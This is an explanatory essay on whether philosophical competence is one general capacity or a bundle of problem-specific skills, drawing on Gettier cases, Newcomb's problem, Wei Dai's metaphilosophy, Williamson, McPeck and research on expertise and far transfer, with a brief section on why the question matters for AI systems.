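# Is philosophical competence one general capacity or a bundle of problem-specific skills?

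## What the two answers claim

Philosophical competence is how good a person or an AI system is at solving philosophical problems. It may be one ability that helps with every philosophical problem, or a collection of skills and pieces of knowledge that each help with only one problem. The answer affects how much weight a philosopher's opinion deserves outside her specialty, and the question has recently become a practical one for people who train AI systems.

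A student might have three problems to work on. One is from epistemology, the study of knowledge, and appears in Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself and also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

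Another problem comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) presented it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* uses the usual sums. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an excellent predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already left, and you must decide whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one.

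The last problem comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In one possible future, ten billion people live excellent lives. In another, the same people live equally well, alongside ten billion more whose lives are good but not as good. Is the larger future better, worse or neither? Can the student work through all three problems with one ability, or does she need a different one for each?

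### The parts of philosophical competence

The answer may differ between parts of philosophical work. The Gettier problem, for example, starts from a case judgment, which is a verdict on a described situation. Here the verdict is that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Someone who does not reach that verdict has nothing to explain.

Newcomb's problem depends more on reconstructing arguments and testing them. The case for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so whatever the opaque box contains, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The case for taking only the opaque box rests on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a person can expect *p* × $1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. The first sum is larger whenever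 *p* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. A student who can state only one of these arguments has not yet seen why there is a problem. To get further, she has to distinguish an act that causes a good outcome from an act that is merely evidence of one. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the million, but does not cause the million to be there.

Population ethics requires invention. The student might propose that the better population is the one with the higher average welfare, a theory called average utilitarianism. On this theory the larger future is worse, because the additional people lower the average. A good critic then looks for a case where the theory gives a badly wrong result. If everyone alive is in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony raises the average and is therefore an improvement on this theory.

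The student must also know how confident to be. All three problems raise conceptual questions, which have no agreed method and no accessible correct answer to check conclusions against, although people can still make progress on them through argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophers nonetheless plausibly know some non-obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism is false. Two people who are equally good at constructing arguments might differ a great deal in how well they can tell such knowledge from a strong hunch.

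Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) models philosophical reasoning more compactly, as proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how the reasoner later proposes and evaluates. Invention is part of proposing, while judging cases and testing arguments are part of evaluating. The dispute over generality is about updating. A student who works on the Gettier problem gains something general if the work changes how she proposes and evaluates across philosophy, but not if it changes only how she handles problems about knowledge. Dai's model is compatible with either result.

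A person may also be better at evaluating philosophical ideas than at inventing them. Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to recognise that Derek Parfit, a leading figure in population ethics, is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. One of these two abilities may be more general than the other.

### Three views and what they predict

According to the general-capacity view, one ability underlies good reasoning on all or most philosophical problems. According to the bundle view, competence is a collection of skills, each specific to a particular problem or concept. The subfield view is an intermediate position, on which a person's skill carries over between problems in one branch of philosophy, such as ethics, but not to other branches.

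Suppose that our student has taken courses only in ethics, that they made her better at the problems they covered, and that she now meets the Gettier problem for the first time. If the general-capacity view is right, once somebody has explained the vocabulary, she should do better than she would have without the courses. She has practised finding counterexamples to principles about right action, and finding a counterexample to a definition of knowledge is much the same exercise. If the subfield view is right, she has acquired a feel for moral considerations, which won't help her decide whether the person in a Gettier case has knowledge. If the bundle view is right, she may be a beginner even in parts of ethics. Months spent on promises and lies would not prepare her to compare populations of different sizes, unless the two topics share a concept she has already mastered.

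| If this view is right | An ethics problem her courses left out | An epistemology problem |
|---|---|---|
| General-capacity view | She does better than before | She does better than before |
| Subfield view | She does better than before | No change |
| Bundle view | No change, unless it shares a concept with a problem she studied | No change, with the same exception |

The subfield and bundle views lead to almost the same prediction for the epistemology problem. To distinguish between them, an experiment also needs a test on ethics material that the courses did not cover.

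Mixed positions are also possible, and perhaps more plausible than the pure ones. Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises could be the same skill in every branch of philosophy, while judgments about cases could depend on long experience with a particular concept. A study of case judgments would then favour the bundle view, and a study of logical exercises would favour the general-capacity view, even if neither study contained a mistake.

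### Three meanings of "general"

People who call philosophical competence general may be making any of three claims. The first is that scores on different problems correlate, so that people who do well on Gettier cases also tend to do well on Newcomb's problem. The second is that training on one problem improves performance on others. The third is that people use the same mental process on each problem. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

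Test scores in different areas of philosophy can correlate even when training in one area does not improve performance in the others. In an invented example, three students take tests in epistemology, decision theory and ethics, then attend a course in ethics and retake all three tests.

| Student | Epistemology, before and after | Decision theory, before and after | Ethics, before | Ethics, after |
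|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 78 | 82 | 97 |
| Ben | 60 | 63 | 58 | 73 |
| Carla | 40 | 41 | 44 | 59 |

Ana comes top in everything and Carla comes last. The correlation between the epistemology and ethics scores is about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The ethics course adds fifteen points to everyone's ethics score and nothing to their other scores. The correlation stays at 0.99, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation. So competence in this group is general in the first meaning, even though the ethics course didn't help outside ethics.

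The example does not require a shared mental process either. Ana may have grown up in a house full of philosophy books and read widely in all three fields, while Carla read in none. Ana would then have three separate stores of knowledge with one common cause. When psychologists summarize correlations like these with a general factor, a single score for each person, that factor could likewise reflect either a shared process or separate stores of knowledge with a common cause.

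Training can also carry over between problems when skill at one doesn't predict skill at another. In a group where people differ only because of what each has happened to read, good epistemologists might be no more likely than others to be good at ethics. A course that taught everyone to check whether a conclusion follows could still raise every score by ten points. And even if people use a single process on every problem, a particular course might not improve that process because it teaches only the names of positions.

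Theoretical writing mostly concerns the third meaning. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* equates philosophical reasoning with the cognitive algorithms people use to break a domain down into suitable higher-level concepts. Dai suggests that philosophy may be a problem-solving technique with unlimited scope, though a painfully slow one. Even if both are right, they don't settle how students or AI systems will perform, because a method may apply to every problem while its users are good at it only where they have practiced.

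### Transfer and selection effects

Psychologists call improvement on tasks that were not part of the training transfer. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks. A student who has worked through the ten coins may cope better with the case of a man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock, which is another justified belief that is true by luck. Far transfer is improvement on dissimilar tasks, such as Newcomb's problem in this student's case. All three views allow near transfer between two Gettier cases, so finding it would do little to decide between them. A study of philosophy students in Warsaw is relevant to whether learning also transfers to less similar problems.

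In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai (2025) offers a possible instance of far transfer from his own life. He tries to explain why he has done well in fields where he was a newcomer. Part of his answer is self-scepticism, which he thinks he learned in cryptography, where flaws are subtle but hard to deny once someone points them out, and where overconfidence soon leads to public embarrassment. If he is right, one part of philosophical competence, knowing how confident to be, transferred from cryptography to decision theory and other fields. But this is one man's recollection, and people who already doubt their own ideas may be more likely to do well in cryptography and stay. Dai is also not confident that a few years of cryptography would have the same effect on someone else.

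The alternative explanation is a selection effect, in which the groups differed before the training and that difference explains who chose it. Suppose ethics students average 70 on an epistemology test and other students average 60. If the two groups would have averaged 70 and 60 on the day they enrolled, the courses contributed nothing to the gap, so it isn't evidence of transfer. Researchers can guard against mistaking selection for transfer by testing people before and after a course, alongside a comparison group. Assigning people to courses at random is better still, but universities rarely allow it.

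If the people who choose ethics were already good at epistemology, this selection effect undermines the inference that studying ethics made them good at it. But it is also some evidence for a kind of generality, that people who are good at one field tend to be good at the other.

### How the question arose for AI

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) recounts becoming interested in the philosophy of science at about fifteen, probability theory at twenty and decision theory at twenty-five. Each time he went on to ask where the theory came from, and by thirty-five this had led him to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it ought to proceed. By then he also thought that the competence of AI systems might depend on the answers to these questions.

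Dai (2019) argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that humans find very hard. Developers could try to give AI systems the answers or an explicit understanding of philosophical reasoning, or have the systems learn such reasoning from people. Dai expects something to go wrong with each approach. He is not much more hopeful about halting technological progress for a long period of reflection or relying on AI systems that defer to their users.

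Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, worries that AI systems may become powerful before they reason well about philosophy. He points out that AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast and cheap feedback, and that philosophy offers neither. He compares AI doing philosophy to the image generators of the time, which produced attractive landscapes but drew people with six fingers on a hand. Bad philosophy is much harder to spot than a sixth finger.

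One commenter asked why AI systems would not become philosophically competent by default, through transfer learning from the philosophical literature together with human judgments of their answers. Dai replied that he was uncertain about many such questions, which left plenty of room for risk. In a comment on Dai's 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already argued that AI systems would probably have much the same strengths and weaknesses as humans, since developers would produce them in a similar way. Dai granted this might happen but thought market demand could lead developers to put far more effort into technical ability. When the research organisation Forethought interviewed him in 2026, one topic was still whether philosophical competence must lag behind coding, mathematics and science.

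That debate is about a broader kind of generality than the one the student's three problems raise. An AI system might have a single ability that covers all of philosophy and still lag in philosophy, if that ability is separate from the one it uses for mathematics. It might also handle Newcomb's problem expertly but reason badly about population ethics. Dai considered this second kind of unevenness too, warning in the discussion below *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that models of philosophical reasoning could fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

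## Arguments from the nature of philosophy and of reasoning

Some writers have tried to work out how general a capacity philosophical competence is by asking what philosophy is and how reasoning works. Several of their arguments start from the lack of an agreed method for conceptual questions.

### A slow method for many problems

Dai builds this lack into his definition of philosophy, as direct work on confusing problems without methods that anyone can state and rely on. His argument for a general capacity runs roughly like this:

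1. Humans have made progress on a wide variety of problems, including some that were so confusing at first that people struggled to say what they were asking.
2. They had no explicit method for these problems when they began.
3. So humans probably have a general-purpose method, which they can use but cannot yet describe.

Dai holds the conclusion tentatively and allows that the method might not solve every problem even with unlimited time. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he connects the method with how people respond to unfamiliar cases. A person who wonders for the first time whether insects deserve moral concern can notice that the case is strange, feel confused and start to reason, whereas a machine-learning system given an input unlike its training data tends to produce a more or less random output.

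A commenter on that post rejected the first premise, writing that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable parts of big questions for a science to answer, but bad at answering questions themselves. Another commenter replied that philosophers often propose answers but fail to convince each other. Dai himself gives a reason why this disagreement is hard to resolve. He compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its earlier output any number of times, and that has solved a problem once it stops revising at the right answer. An observer can't tell whether the current output is final. For example, philosophers were content to define knowledge as justified true belief for some 2,300 years, until Gettier produced his counterexamples.

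Even if the progress is real, humanity made it over centuries, and Dai thinks that a person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence about many philosophical problems in a lifetime. A community of narrow specialists, each good at a single problem, would also make slow progress on a wide range of problems. So the argument gives some support to the idea that the community as a whole has a general method of proposals, objections and replies, but much less to the idea that learning to handle the Gettier problem better prepares our student for Newcomb's.

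A technique for applying solutions from one problem to another would be better evidence. One commenter imagined philosophers discovering "generators", procedures that produce solutions in many areas, perhaps by translating each problem into one of a few standard forms and solving it in that form. The commenter hoped such procedures would be found but did not offer one.

### Dividing a domain into parts

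If philosophers mainly break up big questions, doing so might itself be the general skill. Thane Ruthenis argues for something close to this in the AI Impacts essay on philosophy and wisdom. He thinks philosophers look for higher-level concepts that form what he calls an ontology, a small set that summarises a domain accurately and lets people study its parts separately. For example, the concepts of atoms, molecules and reactions let chemists do their work without knowing any psychology.

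Ruthenis borrows a formal version from the AI researcher John Wentworth. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and let *H* be a proposed summary. The summary is a good one if, for anybody who knows it, the detailed facts carry almost no further information about each other:

*P*(*L*ᵢ | *H* and all the other *L*s) ≈ *P*(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

Suppose you draw a gear from a box with equal numbers of steel and brass gears. A crude magnetic test comes out positive at 90% of spots on a steel gear and 10% of spots on a brass one. The chance of a positive result at any given spot is 50%. If another spot has tested positive, the gear is probably steel, and the chance rises to 82%. But if you know that the gear is steel, the chance is 90% whatever the result at the other spot. The material accounts for all the correlation between the results, so once you know it, you can examine each spot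 by itself.

Ruthenis counts finding *H* as philosophical reasoning, but not applying a known *H*, however cleverly. An engineer who works out how a reactor fault would affect energy policy is only applying a known one. Physicists interpreting quantum mechanics and researchers trying to identify the basic units of a neural network are looking for a new one. Ruthenis extends the account to ethics. A person who dislikes stealing, killing and making people cry can abstract from these feelings to a dislike of hurting people. Values enter only when someone decides which feelings to count. If he is right, every philosophical problem calls for the same operation, and an ability to perform it should help with all of them.

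The account suits Newcomb's problem quite well. Separating what an act causes from what it is evidence for divides one confusing question into two clearer ones. The account suits the Gettier problem less well. The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge is part of the data that a theory of knowledge starts from, and Ruthenis admits that how to choose the *L*s is an open question. The student could be excellent at finding summaries and still start from bad verdicts.

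Even if every philosophical problem calls for the same operation, people may be good at it only where they have practised, as a London taxi driver can find the quickest route in London but not in Lagos. Ruthenis thinks that people search for an ontology by trying out semi-random proposals, using some unidentified heuristics and many concrete examples. If they learn the heuristics from the examples too, a philosopher may have to start again in each domain. Ruthenis discusses researchers who find new ontologies in their own field but are poor philosophers more broadly, and suggests that they could be good ones but aren't interested. The bundle view offers a different explanation, that their skill is limited to their field, and nothing in his definition gives a reason to prefer his.

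### Whether one kind of competence brings the others

One participant in an online discussion about formalising metaphilosophical competence suspected that rationality, philosophical competence and metaphilosophical competence are not sharply distinct, so that anyone with enough of one has enough of all three.

The participant defended this step by step. Someone who understands well enough how philosophy works will be broadly good at it. Metaphilosophy is a kind of philosophy, so a good enough philosopher will be good at that too. A good enough philosopher will also work out what rationality requires, and then act on it. The participant conceded that the step from rationality back to philosophy was the least obvious. It rests on treating philosophy as science with unusually sparse and noisy data, in which intuitions are the data and theories are the hypotheses. For example, utilitarianism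 (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) and deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) each fit a good part of our moral intuitions.

Dai found the conclusion plausible but the argument not very convincing. He objected that someone might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently, and that a robot whose philosophy module was connected only to a loudspeaker could announce what rationality requires without otherwise changing its behavior. People also differ in their philosophical intuitions, and Dai considers good intuitions an important part of philosophical competence that rationality does not obviously provide. Finally, he observed that philosophical competence could consist of several separate scores rather than a single number.

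If philosophical competence is a bundle of separate skills, metaphilosophy may be one more of them, and an otherwise good philosopher may be bad at it. Dai still considered it more likely than not that sufficient philosophical competence brings metaphilosophical competence. But a lot depends on the word "sufficient". A person who is good enough at every branch of philosophy is good at metaphilosophy on any view, including the bundle view. The three views disagree about people who are good at some branches and have not yet tried the others, so an argument about sufficiently competent people does not help settle that disagreement.

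### The problems that are left over

Dai's definition of philosophy can also support the opposite conclusion. Physics, chemistry, economics and psychology all grew out of philosophy and left it as people found methods for them, so at any time philosophy consists of the problems that still lack methods. Things grouped together by what they lack need not have anything else in common. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and nobody expects one drug to cure all idiopathic diseases. Perhaps the Gettier problem, Newcomb's problem and population ethics are all counted as philosophy only because nobody has solved them yet.

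One commenter on Dai's work thinks that the leftover problems differ in kind. Some, such as what counts as art, depend on a choice of definition. Others, such as why the past should be a guide to the future, have solutions that philosophers refuse to accept because they wanted something more general. If that is right, skill at spotting ambiguous definitions would help little with the second kind.

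The same commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over every pattern the data could follow. The commenter inferred that no generally correct way of doing philosophy exists. But the same reasoning would rule out general methods for learning about the physical world, where people have methods that work across a huge range of subjects. Those methods work because the world isn't a random draw from all possible patterns, as the commenter accepts about predicting the future from the past. A general philosophical capacity would likewise need to work only on the problems that people actually meet.

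The argument from leftovers is sound, but it shows only that the problems need not have anything in common. They might still have a lot in common. Even if they don't, the dispute is about the abilities of the people who try to solve them, and those abilities might be general. A good diagnostician with a baffling patient has habits that don't depend on the disease, such as looking for the symptom that doesn't fit. A philosopher may have similar habits, such as looking for the case that breaks a definition. Dai can therefore start from much the same premise and still suspect that a general method exists.

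### McPeck's argument that thinking always has a subject

The philosopher of education John McPeck opposed the idea of general thinking skills altogether. His target was the critical-thinking course, which teaches students to analyse, classify and gather evidence without tying these skills to any discipline. His argument starts from what he considered a conceptual truth:

1. Thinking is always thinking about something in particular, and that something can never be "everything in general".
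2. Critical thinking is a kind of thinking, so it too is always about something in particular.
3. So the phrase "critical thinking", by itself, does not name any skill.

According to *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, McPeck concluded that a course in critical thinking skills has no substantive content unless it teaches them within a specific subject. If he is right, this also counts against the general-capacity view, which posits an ability that people can apply to problems in very different subjects.

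Harvey Siegel, another philosopher of education, answered that McPeck had confused single acts of thinking with thinking as a general activity. Every bicycle ride involves a particular bicycle, but the ability to cycle isn't limited to that bicycle. Another critic pointed out that general composition courses make sense even though all writing is about something. These replies identify a real mistake, since the fact that every act of thinking has a subject doesn't rule out a skill that helps with thinking about every subject. Jonathan Adler, in a critical study of McPeck, likewise thought that the arguments got too much of their plausibility from being so abstract, though he considered many of McPeck's premises important and correct.

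Robert Ennis, who defended teaching critical thinking as a set of general abilities, tried to separate what was right in McPeck's position from what was wrong. In an essay from 1989 he distinguished three claims that people might be making when they call critical thinking subject-specific:

- *Domain specificity* is a claim about learning. People need background knowledge to think well about a topic, and what they learn on one topic rarely carries over to another without help.
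- *Epistemological specificity* is a claim about standards. What counts as a good reason differs between fields, as proof in mathematics differs from documentary evidence in history.
- *Conceptual specificity* is McPeck's claim that a general thinking skill makes no sense.

Ennis found valuable insights in the first two claims, which are also more troubling for the general-capacity view than the conceptual claim is. For example, a proof that one option always gives a better outcome is a reason to choose it in decision theory, but someone who looked only for such proofs would make little progress on the question of what Smith knows.

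He also complained that all three claims rest on a vague term, respectively "domain", "field" and "subject". This vagueness matters for philosophy. If philosophy is one subject, a person can agree with McPeck that skills are subject-specific and still accept the general-capacity view. If ethics and epistemology are separate subjects, McPeck's position amounts to the subfield view, and if Newcomb's problem is a subject by itself, it amounts to the bundle view. McPeck's argument gives no way to choose between these readings, because "something in particular" can be as large or as small as one likes.

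W. M. Davies of the University of Melbourne later wrote of a "generalist–specifist fallacy" in this debate. He had a point, because the two sides are closer than their names suggest. Generalists accept that disciplines differ in their vocabulary and in how they apply arguments, but they assert that a common skill underlies these differences. One sceptic replied that believers in such a skill have to show that it exists, just as believers in ESP and UFOs do. Showing this requires data, some of which comes from trials of critical-thinking courses.

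### General but not specifically philosophical

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, believes that philosophers exaggerate how unusual their discipline is. His work suggests that people may have a capacity that helps with every philosophical problem and just as much with problems outside philosophy. This possibility is easy to overlook when choosing between the three views.

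Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argues that a verdict on a thought experiment is a judgment about what would be true if the story were true. People make such judgments all the time, for instance when they decide that the rice would have burned if they had left it for another ten minutes. Williamson concludes that philosophers rely on this everyday capacity and don't need a special faculty of intuition. He also presents a real Gettier case to show that it makes little difference whether the case is imaginary. Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, adds that evolution would have favoured reliability in these judgments, because a creature choosing between two options has to judge what would happen if it took each one.

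Williamson sees the same continuity in how philosophers support theories. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that we tend to believe the basic principles of mathematics because we can see that their consequences are true, not the other way round. Williamson calls this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Physicists use it to defend fundamental theories, and philosophers can use it to defend a few simple principles that unify many facts. When a subject is too messy for exceptionless laws, scientists build simplified models. A biologist who wonders why species have two sexes and not three can write down rules for three-sex reproduction and calculate what goes wrong. Epistemologists who study uncertainty do something similar with imaginary lotteries in which every buyer knows how many tickets there are.

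Williamson's *Is Philosophy a Science?* calls philosophy a science in the broad sense of a systematic, critical and evidence-based inquiry. Mathematics and scholarly history are also sciences in this sense, although neither is a natural science, and a gifted mathematician can be bad at history. Williamson says that some parts of philosophy resemble mathematics and that others may be more like history. If so, the claim that philosophy is a science fits the view that competence is specific to subfields at least as well as the view that it is one general capacity.

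His claim about everyday judgment supports the idea of a general capacity, but it also leaves room for specialised skill. He notes that long-forgotten experiences help determine how accurately people apply words to imagined situations. Anyone can judge that you would see a tree if you looked around in the middle of a forest, but having looked at distant trees helps you judge whether you would see one two kilometres away. People could therefore use the same mechanism to judge well about knowledge, a concept everyone has used since childhood, and poorly about populations of twenty billion.

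If people have a general capacity that isn't specific to philosophy, Ana, who came top in epistemology, decision theory and ethics, should also do well in biology and history. An ethics course that improved her epistemology would do so by making her a better reasoner, and a biology course might help her just as much. Once someone had explained the vocabulary, a scientist who had never studied philosophy should handle a new philosophical problem about as well as a philosopher who was new to it. In *What Is Philosophy?*, Sunday-Grève attributes to Williamson the view that philosophy takes only curiosity and common sense, which fits this prediction. A study that tests people only on philosophical problems can't distinguish this capacity from a distinctively philosophical one, so it would need comparison tasks from other fields.

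### Dai's challenge and the answers to it

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if Williamson is right that philosophy is not exceptional, then developers who can build systems that automate the natural and formal sciences can also build systems that automate philosophy. But the post's author thinks Dai, who doubts that the same methods would work equally well for the sciences and philosophy, is more likely to be right.

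Dai doubts that philosophy is just another science, because science and mathematics have formal ideals and philosophy has nothing remotely similar. For mathematics he cites logic and set theory. For science he cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure for predicting what comes next in a series of observations. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and bases its prediction on the weighted total. No real computer could carry this out, and Dai calls these formal ideals far from perfect, but Solomonoff induction does state precisely what learning from evidence might ideally be.

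One commenter answered that philosophy is a kind of thinking, and that nobody can formalise thinking without first understanding consciousness. But scientists and mathematicians also think, and their fields developed formal ideals without a theory of consciousness.

The argument from leftovers answers this better. If problems leave philosophy once people have precise methods for them, philosophy will always seem to resist precise methods. How to learn from experience was a philosophical question long before Solomonoff gave it a mathematical answer. This explains why philosophy lacks a formal ideal without supposing that philosophers reason in some peculiar way. Dai's practical worry remains, since developers still have no formal guide for the problems left in philosophy.

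Williamson does not seem to have replied to Dai, but his views suggest a reply. He holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, and that philosophers, like physicists, look for simple theories that explain their evidence. If so, Solomonoff induction might be as good an ideal for philosophy as it is for physics, with verdicts on cases counted among the data. Dai would presumably ask where those verdicts come from and why we should trust them, as he did when he objected that rationality doesn't guarantee good intuitions. The two positions differ mainly on this point. Physicists mostly agree about what their instruments recorded, but philosophers who disagree about a theory often disagree about the cases too.

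Even if Dai is completely right, it does not follow that philosophical competence is general. We should expect the absence of a formal ideal equally whether philosophers share a single method that nobody understands or use a hundred such methods.

### From a possible capacity to an actual one

If McPeck's argument had worked, it would have ruled out a general capacity without any data. Because it fails, such a capacity remains possible, and Ruthenis and Williamson each suggest what it might be like. But arguments of this kind cannot establish whether anybody has it. Similarly, long multiplication works for any two whole numbers, but we cannot tell from the nature of arithmetic whether a particular child knows the method. A child who has memorised the tables up to twelve can answer 7 × 8 without it, so her teacher has to test her on a problem outside the tables, such as 13 × 17.

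## What research on expertise in other fields predicts

It is hard to test how far a philosopher's skill extends because nobody has an answer key for subjects like population ethics. Chess players, surgeons and accountants are easier to test, and psychologists have run experiments since at least 1901 on how far such skills carry over to other tasks. If philosophical skill develops in roughly the same way, their results suggest what to expect from philosophers.

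### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that good moves occur to chess masters sooner than to weaker players, though masters consider no more moves, and perhaps fewer. He also found that a master could look at a position for five seconds and then reconstruct it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then tried to set it up from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

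The master's advantage therefore depended on more than a better memory. Chase and Simon assumed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but that what counts as an item differs between players. A beginner remembers four or five single pieces, while a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks. Five chunks of four pieces make twenty pieces. By the usual estimate, a master knows about 50,000 chunks, learned over years of practice that gradually replaces slow, conscious reasoning with fast recognition. In a further test on nine new positions, the master placed 81% of the pieces correctly, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. He did almost as well on the positions he did not recognise as on those he did, so he was not just remembering famous games.

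That study had only three players, and later research changed some of the details. Gobet and Simon (2000), in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, note that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, which is more than five slots in short-term memory could hold. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes how experts also remember random material from their own field somewhat better than non-experts do. But a random board can contain a few familiar groups by chance, so this advantage is broadly consistent with the idea of chunks.

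Case judgments in philosophy may work in a similar way. Someone who has read hundreds of Gettier cases may see at a glance that a belief in a new one is true by luck. That would be a real skill, but it would not help them compare populations, just as knowing chess openings does not help someone play bridge.

### Kilov's case that expertise is brittle

The philosopher Daniel Kilov argues in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2020) that experts rarely do well even in neighbouring domains and often cope badly with changes in their own.

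In one of his examples, surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery depended on how long they had used the simulator, not on their years of practice or how many keyhole operations they had done. In another, air-traffic controllers, who keep track of many aircraft at once, were no better than the general public at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together, were better than weaker players at mentally rotating Tetris shapes, but not other shapes. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced an old rule about deductions.

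Kilov also cites a study of bridge in which arbitrary changes to the rules harmed experts' play more than novices'. This is weaker evidence than the tax study, because an expert whose play drops from excellent to good has declined more than a novice who was poor throughout, but may still beat the novice.

Kilov argues that even if experts also have a general ability to plan, which these narrow tests miss, it is seldom what makes them experts. In 1998 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players had computers to calculate tactics so they could concentrate on strategy. He drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers.

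Kilov then turns to philosophers, many of whom believe they share a general toolkit. Jonardon Ganeri, for instance, observes that a specialist in Aristotle can ask a visiting speaker good questions about an unrelated topic, because all philosophers learn to spot inconsistencies and hidden assumptions. Kilov sees two obstacles to using such tools in an unfamiliar field.

One reason people get problems wrong is that they don't notice which tool a problem calls for. Suppose you are driving 250 km from Canberra to Sydney and want to take 100 evenly spaced photos, including one at each end. Many people divide 250 by 100 and stop every 2.5 km. But 100 photos have 99 gaps between them, so the right distance is about 2.53 km. A person who builds fences may get this right because they have learned that a fence needs one more post than it has gaps.

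The other obstacle is not knowing enough about the subject to use the tool. Anyone can learn that a trial of a new way to teach mathematics needs a comparison group of similar children. But children differ in family income, personality, the board games they have played and much else, and only someone who knows the research on mathematics education can say which differences matter.

Kilov thinks moral philosophy has the same problem. Bioethicists have to understand medical papers, political philosophers need economics, and even a word such as "function" can mean different things in evolutionary arguments about morality and in medicine. He concludes that a person can be an expert on particular moral issues but is unlikely to be an expert on morality, let alone on philosophy. This is close to the bundle view. He accepts that philosophers often work well in several areas, but he thinks they do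 so by learning each area separately. In response to Ganeri's observation, Kilov says that people remember the brilliant questions and forget the bad ones. He would like someone to record a sample of seminars and check who asks what.

His conclusion is about *expert-level* general skill, but the general-capacity view requires only that our student's ethics courses make her somewhat better at epistemology. The study of air-traffic controllers bears on this weaker claim because it compared controllers with ordinary people. The simulator study compared surgeons with each other, so it is consistent with all of them being better than the rest of us. Many of Kilov's examples also involve speed or perception. A philosopher can spend a year on one objection and read up on whatever she doesn't know, so at least the second obstacle should be less serious for her than for someone who must act at once.

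### Training one skill to improve another

Comparisons between experts and other people also leave room for selection effects, so a training experiment is more informative. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on marking other kinds of words. In another part of the project, they trained six people on one task and measured the effect on a related one. They concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two share identical elements, and can even make people worse at a similar task. Thorndike came to believe that training the mind means developing thousands of separate capacities.

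The theory of identical elements sounds like the bundle view, but its predictions for philosophy depend on what the elements are. If finding a counterexample is the same operation in epistemology and in ethics, the theory predicts that practice in one field will help in the other.

Later researchers tested the more ambitious hope that demanding activities make children cleverer in general. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined many experiments on teaching children chess or music or training their working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They measured the effects on other abilities, such as intelligence, mathematics and reading, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.34 means that the average trained child does better than about 63% of untrained children, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

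| Training | All studies | Control group did nothing special | Control group did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column matters most because children who start something new may become excited about it or expect to improve, and may do better on tests for that reason alone. An active control group does a different new activity, so it has the same excitement and expectations. In comparisons with such groups, the effects of music and memory training almost disappeared. Memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls.

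Chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet argue that this is because cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, then pooled the meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 people and adding video games to the list. Average far transfer was 0.12, but it fell to zero when they used only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. However, *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control group made no difference, though the review also calls the evidence for far transfer practically non-existent.

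These results are a good reason to doubt that working on the Gettier problem improves a person's thinking about everything else. They are less informative about transfer within philosophy. Gobet and Sala's example of near transfer is studying algebra to improve in geometry, and their example of far transfer is studying algebra to improve in Chinese. Much of the disagreement among the three views is about whether epistemology is as close to ethics as algebra is to geometry, or as distant as algebra is from Chinese.

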